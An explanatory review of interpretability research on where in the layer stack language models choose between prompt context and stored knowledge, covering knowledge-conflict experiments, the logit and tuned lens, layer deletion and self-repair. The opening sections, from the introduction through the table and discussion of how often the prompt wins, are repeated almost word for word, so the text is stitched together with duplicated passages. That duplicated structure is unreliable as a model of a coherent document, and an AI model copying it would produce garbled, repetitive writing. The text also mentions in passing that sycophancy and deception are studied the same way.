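# At what depth language models choose between the prompt and their stored knowledge

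## How a transformer builds an answer, and what committing to one means

A large language model can answer a factual question from the text of the prompt or from the knowledge that training stored in its weights. The two usually agree. Researchers have tried to find where in the network one source prevails when they disagree. These networks are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers in a fixed order, typically a few dozen, so "where" means how deep in the stack. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

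Many products put retrieved documents into the prompt so that the model can use facts newer than its training, which only works if the model follows the prompt over its stored knowledge. But the prompt can also contain a forged document or a user's mistaken opinion, and then the model should rely on what it has stored. If the model chose between the two at a known and stable depth, engineers could monitor the choice and change it there. Researchers have asked the same question about depth for sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated view against an answer the model would otherwise give), refusal and deception.

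In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) put the sentence "The capital of France is London" in the prompt and then ask for the capital of France. London is the context answer, which the prompt supports, and Paris is the memory answer, which the model gives when the sentence is absent. A prompt creates a knowledge conflict when these two answers differ, and source selection is the model's internal choice between them.

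### The parts of the network

A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through the layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they received. Writing h(ℓ) for the vector at one position after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) for what that layer's attention and MLP contribute:

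h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

This running sum is the residual stream. Later layers read what earlier layers added to it. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this dependence by removing one layer's contribution from the input of a later layer.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates attention with the word "bank". The token's vector may point towards finance at first, then towards a river after attention heads add information from "water" and "mud" earlier in the sentence. MLPs supply much of the factual knowledge a model recalls, but the roles of attention and MLPs are only roughly separate. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that her group could remove most of the MLP neurons they examined without changing a model's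 predictions much, and suspects that attention weights store knowledge too.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. The logits for the first token of the answer come directly from the final prompt token's vector alone. Researchers can apply the same output step to a vector from an intermediate layer to see which tokens score highest at that point, a technique called the logit lens.

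In the France prompt, the vector at the final token starts out representing little more than a question mark. Attention heads can bring in "London" from a few tokens earlier. "Paris" appears nowhere in the text, so the weights have to supply it from the association with "France". Whichever of the two has the higher logit after the last layer is the more probable answer. No layer is designated to choose between them. Any layer can add something that favours "London", and any later layer can outweigh it. If the model does settle on an answer at a particular depth, that depth emerged from training, and finding it requires measurement.

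### How often the prompt wins

Two early behavioural results looked contradictory. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in passages with a wrong one and found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues gave models fluent passages supporting a wrong answer, and the models followed them about 96% of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) attributes the difference to coherence, because a passage with one name swapped still describes the original person or place, which makes the false name look out of place. This is a plausible reading of the older studies, but the 2026 experiments do not test it because they did not vary coherence.

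They do test whether it matters that stored knowledge is brought in explicitly. Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions, mostly on subjects such as films and books, and sorted them into three groups by their subject's Wikipedia page views. In one condition, five chat models received a single false sentence and then the question. In another, each model's own earlier answer appeared as its previous turn in the conversation, and the user then reported that a new source disagreed. In a smaller run of 100 questions, an instruction told the models to rely on their own knowledge, with the false sentence still present. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

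| Model | Sentence alone, obscure subjects | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
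| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

Models almost always follow a false sentence presented on its own, except for Llama on famous subjects. Some of the claims Llama resisted were absurd, such as an Assyrian king being the father of the American senator Rand Paul, but in most of those cases it knew the right answer. Once a model has given its own answer, the subject's fame affects how often it follows the false sentence. This holds for every model except Gemini, where the effect is small and does not pass all of the statistical checks. How the earlier answer is presented also matters. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when a single message told it what it had said earlier, compared with 84.0% when the earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation.

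Without a document, the models got only 40% to 62% of the questions right, so on obscure subjects the "memory" was often a guess. The main analysis does not control for this, so I would not read the table purely as a contest between two firm answers. DeepSeek's figures after its own answer are also lower than they would otherwise be, because about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither answer.

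## How a transformer builds an answer, and what committing to one means

A large language model can answer a factual question from two sources: the text of the prompt, and the knowledge that training stored in its weights. The two usually agree. Researchers have tried to find where inside the network the model comes to favour one source over the other when they disagree. These networks are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers in a fixed order, typically a few dozen, so "where" means how deep in the stack. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

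Many products put retrieved documents into the prompt so that the model can use facts newer than its training, and those products need the model to follow the prompt. But the prompt may also contain a forged document or a user's mistaken opinion, in which case the model should rely on its stored knowledge instead. If models made this choice at a known and stable depth, engineers could monitor it and change it there. Researchers have also asked at what depth models commit to sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated view against an answer the model would otherwise give), refusal and deception.

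In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) put the sentence "The capital of France is London" in the prompt and then ask for the capital of France. London is the context answer, the one the prompt supports, and Paris is the memory answer, the one the model gives without that sentence. A prompt creates a knowledge conflict when these two answers differ, and source selection is the model's internal choice between them.

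### The parts of the network

A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through the layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each position separately. Both add their output to the vector they received. Writing h(ℓ) for the vector at one position after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) for what that layer's attention and MLP contribute:

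h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

This running sum is the residual stream. Later layers read what earlier layers added to it. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) tests this dependence by removing one layer's contribution from a later layer's input.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates attention with the word "bank". The token's vector may point towards finance on its own, but it points towards a river once attention heads have added information from "water" and "mud" earlier in the text. MLPs supply much of the recalled factual knowledge, though the two components' roles are not cleanly separated. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports that her group could remove most of the MLP neurons they examined without changing a model's predictions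 much. She suspects that attention weights store knowledge too.

After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. A higher logit means a more probable next token. The model predicts the first token of the answer directly from only the vector at the final prompt token. Researchers can apply the same output step to a vector from a middle layer to see which tokens score highest there, a technique called the logit lens.

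In the France prompt, the vector at the final token starts out representing little more than a question mark. Attention heads can bring in "London" from a few tokens back. "Paris" appears nowhere in the text, so it has to come from the association with "France" stored in the weights. Whichever of the two has the higher logit after the last layer is the more likely output. No layer is designed to make the choice. Any layer can add something to the vector that favours "London", and any later layer can outweigh it. If the choice is settled at a particular depth, that depth is a result of training and has to be found by measurement.

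### How often the prompt wins

Two early behavioural results looked contradictory. In 2021 Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in passages with a wrong one and found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. In 2024 Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and models followed them about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to coherence. A passage with one name swapped still describes the original person or place, so the false name fits it badly. This explanation of the older studies is plausible, but the new experiments did not vary coherence, so they do not test it.

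They do test whether it matters that stored knowledge comes into play explicitly. Jeripity Venkata took 450 questions, mostly about creative works, and sorted them into three groups by the Wikipedia page views of their subject. In one condition, five chat models were given a single false sentence and then the question. In another, the conversation included each model's own earlier answer as its previous turn, and the user then reported that a new source disagreed. In a smaller run of 100 questions, the models were explicitly told to rely on their own knowledge, with the false sentence still in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

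| Model | Sentence alone, obscure subjects | Sentence alone, famous subjects | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
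| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

When the prompt contains only a single false sentence, the models follow it almost every time, except for Llama on famous subjects. Some of the claims Llama rejected were absurd, such as one that an Assyrian king was the father of the American senator Rand Paul, but in most cases it simply knew the right answer. Once a model has given its own answer, the subject's fame affects how often it follows the false sentence. The exception is Gemini, where the effect is small and doesn't hold up in every statistical check. How the earlier answer is presented also matters. GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time when a single message told it what it had said earlier, compared with 84.0% when the earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation.

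Some of these figures reflect guesses and hedging as well as choices between two firm answers. With no document, the models got only 40% to 62% of the questions right, so on obscure subjects the "memory" was often a guess, and the main analysis does not control for this. DeepSeek's low scores after its own answer are partly due to hedging, since about a quarter of its replies in that condition gave neither answer.

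Models follow the prompt over their stored knowledge at least as reliably when the prompt contains real documents. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) collected questions that three open models got wrong from memory and supplied genuine passages containing the right answer. The models kept their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on model and dataset, and did so more often when that answer also appeared in the passage. But about a fifth of the replies changed to a different wrong answer, so a model can give up its stored answer and still fail to read the document correctly.

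Smaller models with bare prompts behave much less uniformly. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, ran 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters on prompts of the France type, covering 218 countries, and found that the models gave the memory answer about 30% of the time on average. Larger models gave it more often. Most models also gave it more often for countries that people write about a lot, although this second effect vanished in the two largest Qwen3 models. Post-training, the tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, did not shift the results in a consistent direction. On capitals, it raised memory answers by 41 percentage points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models and lowered them by 10 in Qwen3.

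Changes in phrasing had the largest effects. Qwen3-14B never gave the memory answer when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is". Replacing the false sentence with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens raised context answers in all 31 models. Irrelevant text between the false sentence and the question had inconsistent effects. A paragraph on plant cells raised context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered them in several Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models. Stating the false sentence twice brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% context answers.

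The same study included a control in which the sentence denied the false claim (the capital "is not" London). The smallest Pythia model still favoured London 97% of the time, while the denial reduced the 12-billion-parameter version's rate from 51% to 9%. When the small model appears to follow the context, it seems to be copying a nearby city name without weighing sources. Fouilhé and colleagues also point out that small models often lack stored knowledge to weigh against the prompt. Several could not name a single book's author even without a conflict.

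These models rely more on memory as they get larger, which is a little odd given that commercial systems almost always follow a single sentence in the prompt. Post-training on document tasks and the chat format probably explain the difference, but neither study compares the two settings directly.

How a claim is presented also matters. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) kept a false claim fixed and changed only its stated authority. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim 90% of the time when it was worded like "grass is definitely purple", and 14% of the time when the prompt called it an unverified rumour. Changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" moved the rate by about one point. The kind of fact may matter too. Augenstein reports that models resist a contradicting document more when the fact changes over time or is disputed than when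 it never changes, and that this predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata looked for a related effect, using how often editors revise a subject's Wikidata entry, and found none. But those questions concerned stable facts, where revisions are weak evidence that the fact itself has changed. Augenstein adds that synthetic tests exaggerate how often models reject context.

Source selection depends on both the model and the prompt. A layer that researchers locate using the question-and-answer format may not be the right one for the "Of course" format, even in the same model.

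### Measuring depth

Models differ in their number of layers, so comparing them requires a common scale. Relative depth, in the form that *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) uses, is

relative depth = layer index / (number of layers − 1)

with the first layer numbered 0. It runs from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. In a 32-layer model such as Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 lies at 12/31 = 0.39, layer 16 at 16/31 = 0.52 and layer 24 at 24/31 = 0.77. One layer is worth about 0.03. Conventions vary by roughly that amount: Shih and colleagues divide by the number of layers, which puts layer 20 of a 28-layer model at 0.71, where the formula above gives 0.74. Differences that small mean nothing. Nor do two layers at the same relative depth in different models necessarily perform the same computation.

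Depth in the network is also distinct from position in the text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the residual stream as running vertically through the layers and attention as running horizontally across token positions. The model passes through all its layers again for each new token. In the France prompt, it chooses between London and Paris across the layers at the final prompt token, before it has written anything. A model that writes out its reasoning first may settle on its answer partway through that reasoning, and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) measures that timing separately from depth.

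### Four events that share a name

Researchers use "commitment" and related terms for at least four events. These are easiest to see when the France prompt includes an instruction to ignore the context, as in Minder and colleagues' experiments.

In registration, a cue reaches the final prompt token before any answer can be read there. In the France prompt, the cue is the instruction. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, study a different cue, a user's remark that a wrong option in a multiple-choice question is correct. They distinguish the registration of this cue from answer retrieval, in which the network writes a specific answer into the final token in a form that maps directly to output words.

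Source selection is the point at which the state of the final token determines whether the prompt or memory will supply the answer. Minder and colleagues argue that any network solving the task must extract the memory answer, extract the context answer and decide between them, in some order. It could extract both Paris and London and then choose. A version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for the task seems instead to select a source first and extract the answer later. Transplanting attention outputs from layers 12 to 16 between runs with opposite instructions switched the answer, yet the context answer stayed improbable until after layer 24.

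Stability, the last of the four, means that the eventual answer stays ahead from some layer on. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) look for stability in multiple-choice questions without a knowledge conflict. They use the logit lens to rank the options at every layer, then pick the layer where the eventual answer's average rank improves most.

All three groups studied Llama-3.1-8B, which allows a direct comparison.

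| Event | In the France prompt | Estimated layer in Llama-3.1-8B | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | The instruction reaches the final token | From about 12 (Chen and colleagues) | 0.39 |
| Source selection | Memory will supply the answer | 12 to 16 (Minder and colleagues) | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| Answer retrieval | "Paris" becomes readable | From 17 (Chen and colleagues); around 24 (Minder and colleagues) | 0.55; 0.77 |
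| Stability | "Paris" stays ahead of "London" | 17 (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, who count from 1 and call it 18) | 0.55 |

Both estimates at layer 17 come from reading option letters with the logit lens, so their agreement is reassuring but not surprising. The later estimate for retrieval comes from a different method, used on a fine-tuned model that had to produce names. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

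"Stability" also overstates what happens in Llama. Just after the jump, the eventual answer's average rank among four options was between 1.4 and 2.0, depending on the test set, where 1.0 would mean it always ranked first. On one of the four test sets, the jump came at layer 23 by the paper's count. The description fits the Qwen model much better, with average ranks between 1.01 and 1.09.

Commitment therefore needs to be defined, and it can be defined in two ways. In the read-out sense, it is the depth from which the eventual answer stays ahead of the alternatives, as measured by the logit lens or by a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal vectors. The causal sense relies on activation patching, in which researchers take the final token's vector from one run and insert it at the same layer of another run. Commitment in this sense is the depth from which the insertion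 makes the second run give the first run's answer.

The two senses can give different layers for the same model and the same questions. Chen and colleagues found that transplants began to shift Llama's answer from around layer 12, five layers before the logit lens showed any answer taking the lead. The lens detects only information that already lines up with output words, so it misses a choice that the model has registered in another form. It can also show an answer too early. According to *PatchLens* (2026), a token that ranks first at layer 10 may lose its place to what later layers write, which is why the read-out sense requires an answer to stay ahead. Read-out results therefore tend to point to the later part of the network. Across all the model families that Fouilhé and colleagues tested, the logit lens decisively separated the context answer from the memory answer only in the second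 half of the layers, but this doesn't show how much earlier the choice had begun to form.

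## Removing and reordering layers to test for stages of computation

Searching for the depth at which a model settles on London or Paris only makes sense if layers at different depths perform different computations. Researchers have tested this by deleting or reordering layers and measuring how much the output changes.

To delete a layer, they pass the vector from the layer below straight to the layer above. To swap two neighbours, they run the later one first. Write f₁(h) for everything the earlier layer adds to a vector h, and f₂(h) for what the later one adds. The normal order gives

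h + f₁(h) + f₂(h + f₁(h))

and the swapped order gives

h + f₂(h) + f₁(h + f₂(h))

Swapping two adjacent layers barely changes the output if neither layer's contribution depends much on the other's output. If every layer carried out a step that the next one needed, any deletion or swap would ruin the output. If all layers made small, similar corrections, no single deletion would matter much. A network with stages should fall between these two cases, and the order of its layers should matter much more across the boundary between two stages than within one.

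### Four proposed stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer in turn and swapped each neighbouring pair in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining them. Away from the first and last layers, the models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions in every model, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect in some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle layers, swapping did less damage than deleting.

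From these results and other measurements on 16 models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, they hypothesised four stages:

- Detokenization, in the first layers, joins fragments into words and names. Attention there falls mostly on nearby tokens, and one early head in Pythia-2.8B carries information from the first fragments of words such as "refurbishments" to the last.
- Feature engineering, up to about the midpoint, builds representations of meaning. Probes on the middle layers are the best at telling whether a word like "bank" has the same sense in two sentences, though they get only about 60% right where guessing gives 50%. The logit lens still shows no confident prediction.
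- Prediction ensembling, from about the midpoint, turns those representations into candidate tokens. Logit-lens predictions start to approach the final one, and MLP neurons that promote particular tokens become common.
- Residual sharpening, in the last layers, removes unlikely candidates. Neurons that suppress particular tokens come to outnumber those that promote them. Running a block of five layers from the second half twice makes the output more confident.

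The deletions support only part of this scheme. They separate fragile layers at either end from robust ones in the middle, but feature engineering and prediction ensembling both lie largely in the middle. The evidence for the boundary between those two stages comes from the logit lens, probes and neuron counts. The first layer's fragility is ambiguous, because removing it gives every later layer a kind of input that it never received in training. That would severely disrupt the model whatever the first layer's job was. Lad and colleagues call the boundaries approximate and acknowledge that one layer may take part in several stages.

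A later experiment gives more direct evidence of detokenization. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole and measured how closely the vector at the last fragment came to match the whole word's. In Llama-2-7B, "po" plus "or" recovers "poor" well, but "err" plus "or" recovers "error" badly. Across thousands of such pairs, transplanting the second layer's attention output from the successful run into the failed one moved the failed run 53% of the way towards the successful run's word. A comparable transplant between ordinary two-word phrases, which need no joining, had about an eighth of the effect.

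All twelve models tested join word fragments, a step called detokenization, within the first 6% to 30% of their layers. The number of layers required depends on how the model represents token order. It takes 1 to 5 layers in models with rotary encoding, which gives attention access to relative distances, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a vector for each absolute position. The same relative depth can therefore fall after detokenization in one model and during it in another. The method needs an unsplit version of each word for comparison, so it leaves out rare names that tokenizers always split, which appear often in factual questions.

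The claim that the middle layers are redundant looks less secure. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared swapping two layers with a harsher test, copying one layer's weights over another's so that one computation disappears. In Qwen3-8B, the two tests ranked different layers as safe to remove, and removing the layers chosen by swapping did several times less damage than removing those chosen by copying. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests did equally well. A common shortcut, choosing layers whose output vectors look alike, picked layer 7 in Qwen3-8B, and deleting it raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 9.6%. Swapping picked layer 17, and deleting that layer raised perplexity by 2.5%.

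A layer may perform useful computation even if the model can do without it. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) reports that repeating a block of four middle layers, without further training, improved performance on simple reasoning tasks.

### Whether later layers do new work

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, skipped layers in Llama-3.1-70B on school maths problems and measured the effect on later layers and on the output. Skipping a layer in the first half changed what later layers added much more than skipping one in the second half did, but both affected the current prediction about as strongly. When they skipped second-half layers only at earlier tokens, the predictions at later tokens barely changed, except for some layers at the very top. The second half seems to refine the current token's prediction in largely independent steps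 and to compute little that the model reuses.

The main results come from only ten problems, but other measurements point to the same depth. Near the midpoint, the layers switch from mostly cancelling parts of the residual stream to mostly reinforcing them, and the logit lens starts to agree with the final output. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that later layers have a similarly weak effect in models trained on protein sequences, so the pattern is not limited to language.

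None of this rules out a late choice between the prompt and stored knowledge. If London and Paris are both strong candidates at the midpoint, small, independent adjustments in later layers could still determine which one ranks higher in the output.

Csordás and colleagues also tested whether deeper models use their extra layers for extra steps of computation. Llama did not rely more on its later layers for harder maths problems or for questions that chain several facts together. They then trained linear maps to predict the vectors of the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B from those of the 28-layer Qwen2.5-1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers. This gives some support for comparing models by relative depth, at least within a family. However, a good linear map shows only that two layers carry related information,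 which they may compute differently.

The pattern may come from training on general text. Small models trained from scratch on maths alone did use more depth for later steps of a calculation.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) also argues that most layers do not build new abstractions from the output of earlier ones. It estimates that the prediction error due to limited depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers.

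Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. Versions trained to reason at length used no more of their depth than ordinary ones, and harder tasks changed the depth used very little. Hu and colleagues used three markers for the transition from computation to refinement: where layers switch from cancelling to reinforcing, where the logit lens's divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum, and where the lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3. The table gives the relative depth of each marker for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding.

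| Model | Layers start reinforcing | Divergence halves | Top five tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The choice of marker matters more here than model size. In the 14-billion-parameter model, refinement begins just past the middle by one definition and almost at the top by another. The logit-lens markers can also vary widely between tasks. In one small reasoning model, the divergence marker fell at layer 1 on school maths and at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

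### Recalling a fact in steps

Factual recall is the clearest case of staged computation, because researchers can follow a fact from one token position to another. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". They added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which tended to stop the model from giving the correct answer. They then restored individual internal states to see which ones made the model answer correctly again.

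Over 1,000 facts, the noise cut the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the name, at layer 15 of 48 (relative depth 0.32), recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at a second site, the final prompt token in the last layers. Experiments of this kind restore several adjacent layers at once (ten in one example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023)), so the MLP figures describe regions of the network rather than any single layer.

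Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how the fact moves between those two sites. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they stopped the final token from attending to chosen positions for a few layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle to upper layers cut the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt cut it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect at earlier layers. They also applied the logit lens to the last token of the name. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens were words associated with the subject, such as "Marvel" and "Stark" for Iron Man.

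Geva and colleagues describe three steps by which a model answers a plain question about the capital of France. Early MLPs enrich the vector at "France" with associated words, including "Paris". Attention then carries the relation, "capital", to the final token. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract "Paris" from the enriched vector. They observed such extraction in about 70% of predictions.

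Later work has complicated this account. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found several mechanisms whose contributions add up at the final token. Some attention heads respond mainly to the subject, some to the relation and some to both, and MLPs also contribute. A subject head can promote facts unrelated to the question. Each mechanism also supports some wrong answers, but the correct answer receives the most support in total. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that the depth of recall also varies within an answer, with the first token of a multi-token answer needing more layers than the rest.

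Early MLPs do not play this role in every model family either. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed it in GPT and Llama models, but found that the earliest attention layers contributed more than the MLPs in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Restoring early attention helped recall a great deal, but corrupting it again did little harm, and the effect only became clear when they zeroed five consecutive layers.

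Qwen may not store its facts in those attention layers. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a strong early-attention effect at the subject in GPT-J and attributed it to the model recognising the name and joining its parts. Zeroing attention at that token would disrupt this joining as well as any stored facts.

### Why later layers hide the damage

Deleting a layer shows what a network cannot do without it, which may be less than what the layer normally does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed single attention layers during factual recall and found that another attention layer compensated. They also found that late MLPs normally make the leading token less likely. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have explained the compensation.

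Suppose a layer adds 2 to the logit for "Paris", and a late MLP then takes 1 off because "Paris" is in the lead. Without the layer, "Paris" no longer leads and the MLP takes nothing off. The final logit falls by 1, half of what the layer contributed. In general,

measured effect = direct contribution − compensation

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual attention heads and found this compensation, called self-repair, in several model families, on general text as well as on narrow tasks. On average, self-repair restored only part of a head's direct effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the full effect. Researchers therefore cannot correct for it with a fixed factor.

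Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the vector by a measure of its size. Removing one contribution can shrink the vector, and dividing by a smaller number makes the remaining contributions larger. Another part comes from a few neurons that normally erase some of the head's output and erase less when the head is removed.

### What deletion can say about a choice

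Deleting and swapping layers can show which depths a model depends on across ordinary text, but these tests are poorly suited to finding where it chooses between the prompt and its stored knowledge. Lad and colleagues averaged their results over a million tokens of general text, which seldom contains a conflict between the two. A model could keep 95% of its predictions after losing a layer and still change its answer to every conflict prompt, because such prompts are rare enough to all fall within the other 5%.

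Even on prompts that conflict with a model's stored knowledge, removing a layer would not show whether that layer chooses between the two. Suppose a model gives the prompt's answer, "London", but gives its stored answer, "Paris", when layer 14 is removed. Layer 14 may have selected the prompt over memory, or it may have copied "London" to the final token or carried an instruction to trust the text. If the answer stays the same, later layers may have compensated for the removal. To tell these possibilities apart, an experiment has to leave the layer in place and change only the information about which source to use.

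## Reading answers and conflict signals from intermediate layers

Researchers can also leave every layer in place and examine the vectors that pass between layers. This does not disturb the computation, so later layers have no damage to compensate for. The vectors are hard to interpret, so researchers use the logit lens and probes.

### Turning a middle layer into words

Write W for the output matrix, norm for the final normalisation, and h(ℓ) for the vector at the final prompt token after layer ℓ. The model's real logits are

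W · norm(h(ℓ) + everything the later layers add)

The logit lens drops the second term:

W · norm(h(ℓ))

It gives the prediction the model would make if the later layers added nothing. Suppose a 32-layer model processes the France prompt and, ignoring normalisation, the lens gives these logits:

| After layer | London | Paris | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 | Paris |
| 24 | 4 | 3 | London |
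| 31 (last) | 4 | 5 | Paris |

Layers 17 to 24 add 3 to London and 1 to Paris, which puts London ahead. The last seven layers add 2 to Paris and nothing to London, so Paris is ahead again. In each row the leader is ahead by 1, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable as the other answer. In the read-out sense, this model commits to Paris somewhere after layer 24, even though Paris was also ahead at layer 16.

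The lens relies on the assumption that layer 16 already represents "London" and "Paris" along the same directions as the last layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that this assumption often fails. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top word was often just the input word in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was so consistently biased toward some words that its average predictions differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a tiny Pythia model and one about 75 times larger differ by 0.0068 bits.

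Their remedy, the tuned lens, adjusts the vector before decoding it:

W · norm(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

A tuned lens has a separate matrix A(ℓ) and offset b(ℓ) for each layer, fitted on ordinary text so that its output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. In the example, suppose layer 16 stores its support for London where the last layer stores support for Paris, and vice versa. A matrix that swaps the two turns the first row into London 2, Paris 1. Without that correction, a logit lens can miss an answer that is already there. The offset approximates what later layers usually add. If they usually add 2 to Paris, the tuned lens gives London 2, Paris 3 at layer 16, although the vector there favours London. A tuned lens can therefore show an answer before the network has computed it.

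### Answers that lead and then lose

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 solved examples before each question, such as sentences with a sentiment label. In one condition the labels were all right, and in another they were all wrong in a consistent way (for example, every positive sentence was labelled "negative"). Given wrong labels, the model could imitate the examples or rely on what it had learned about the labels' meaning, so the conflict was over a task rather than a fact.

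Accuracy measured with the logit lens was similar for correct and wrong labels in the early layers and then diverged. In GPT-J, the split came between layers 13 and 14, near the middle of the network, on all but two datasets. Accuracy with wrong labels fell after that point. Decoding from layer 16 instead of the last layer raised GPT-J's average accuracy with wrong labels over 14 tasks from 37.4% to 47.7%, and lowered its accuracy with correct labels by only about 1.5 points.

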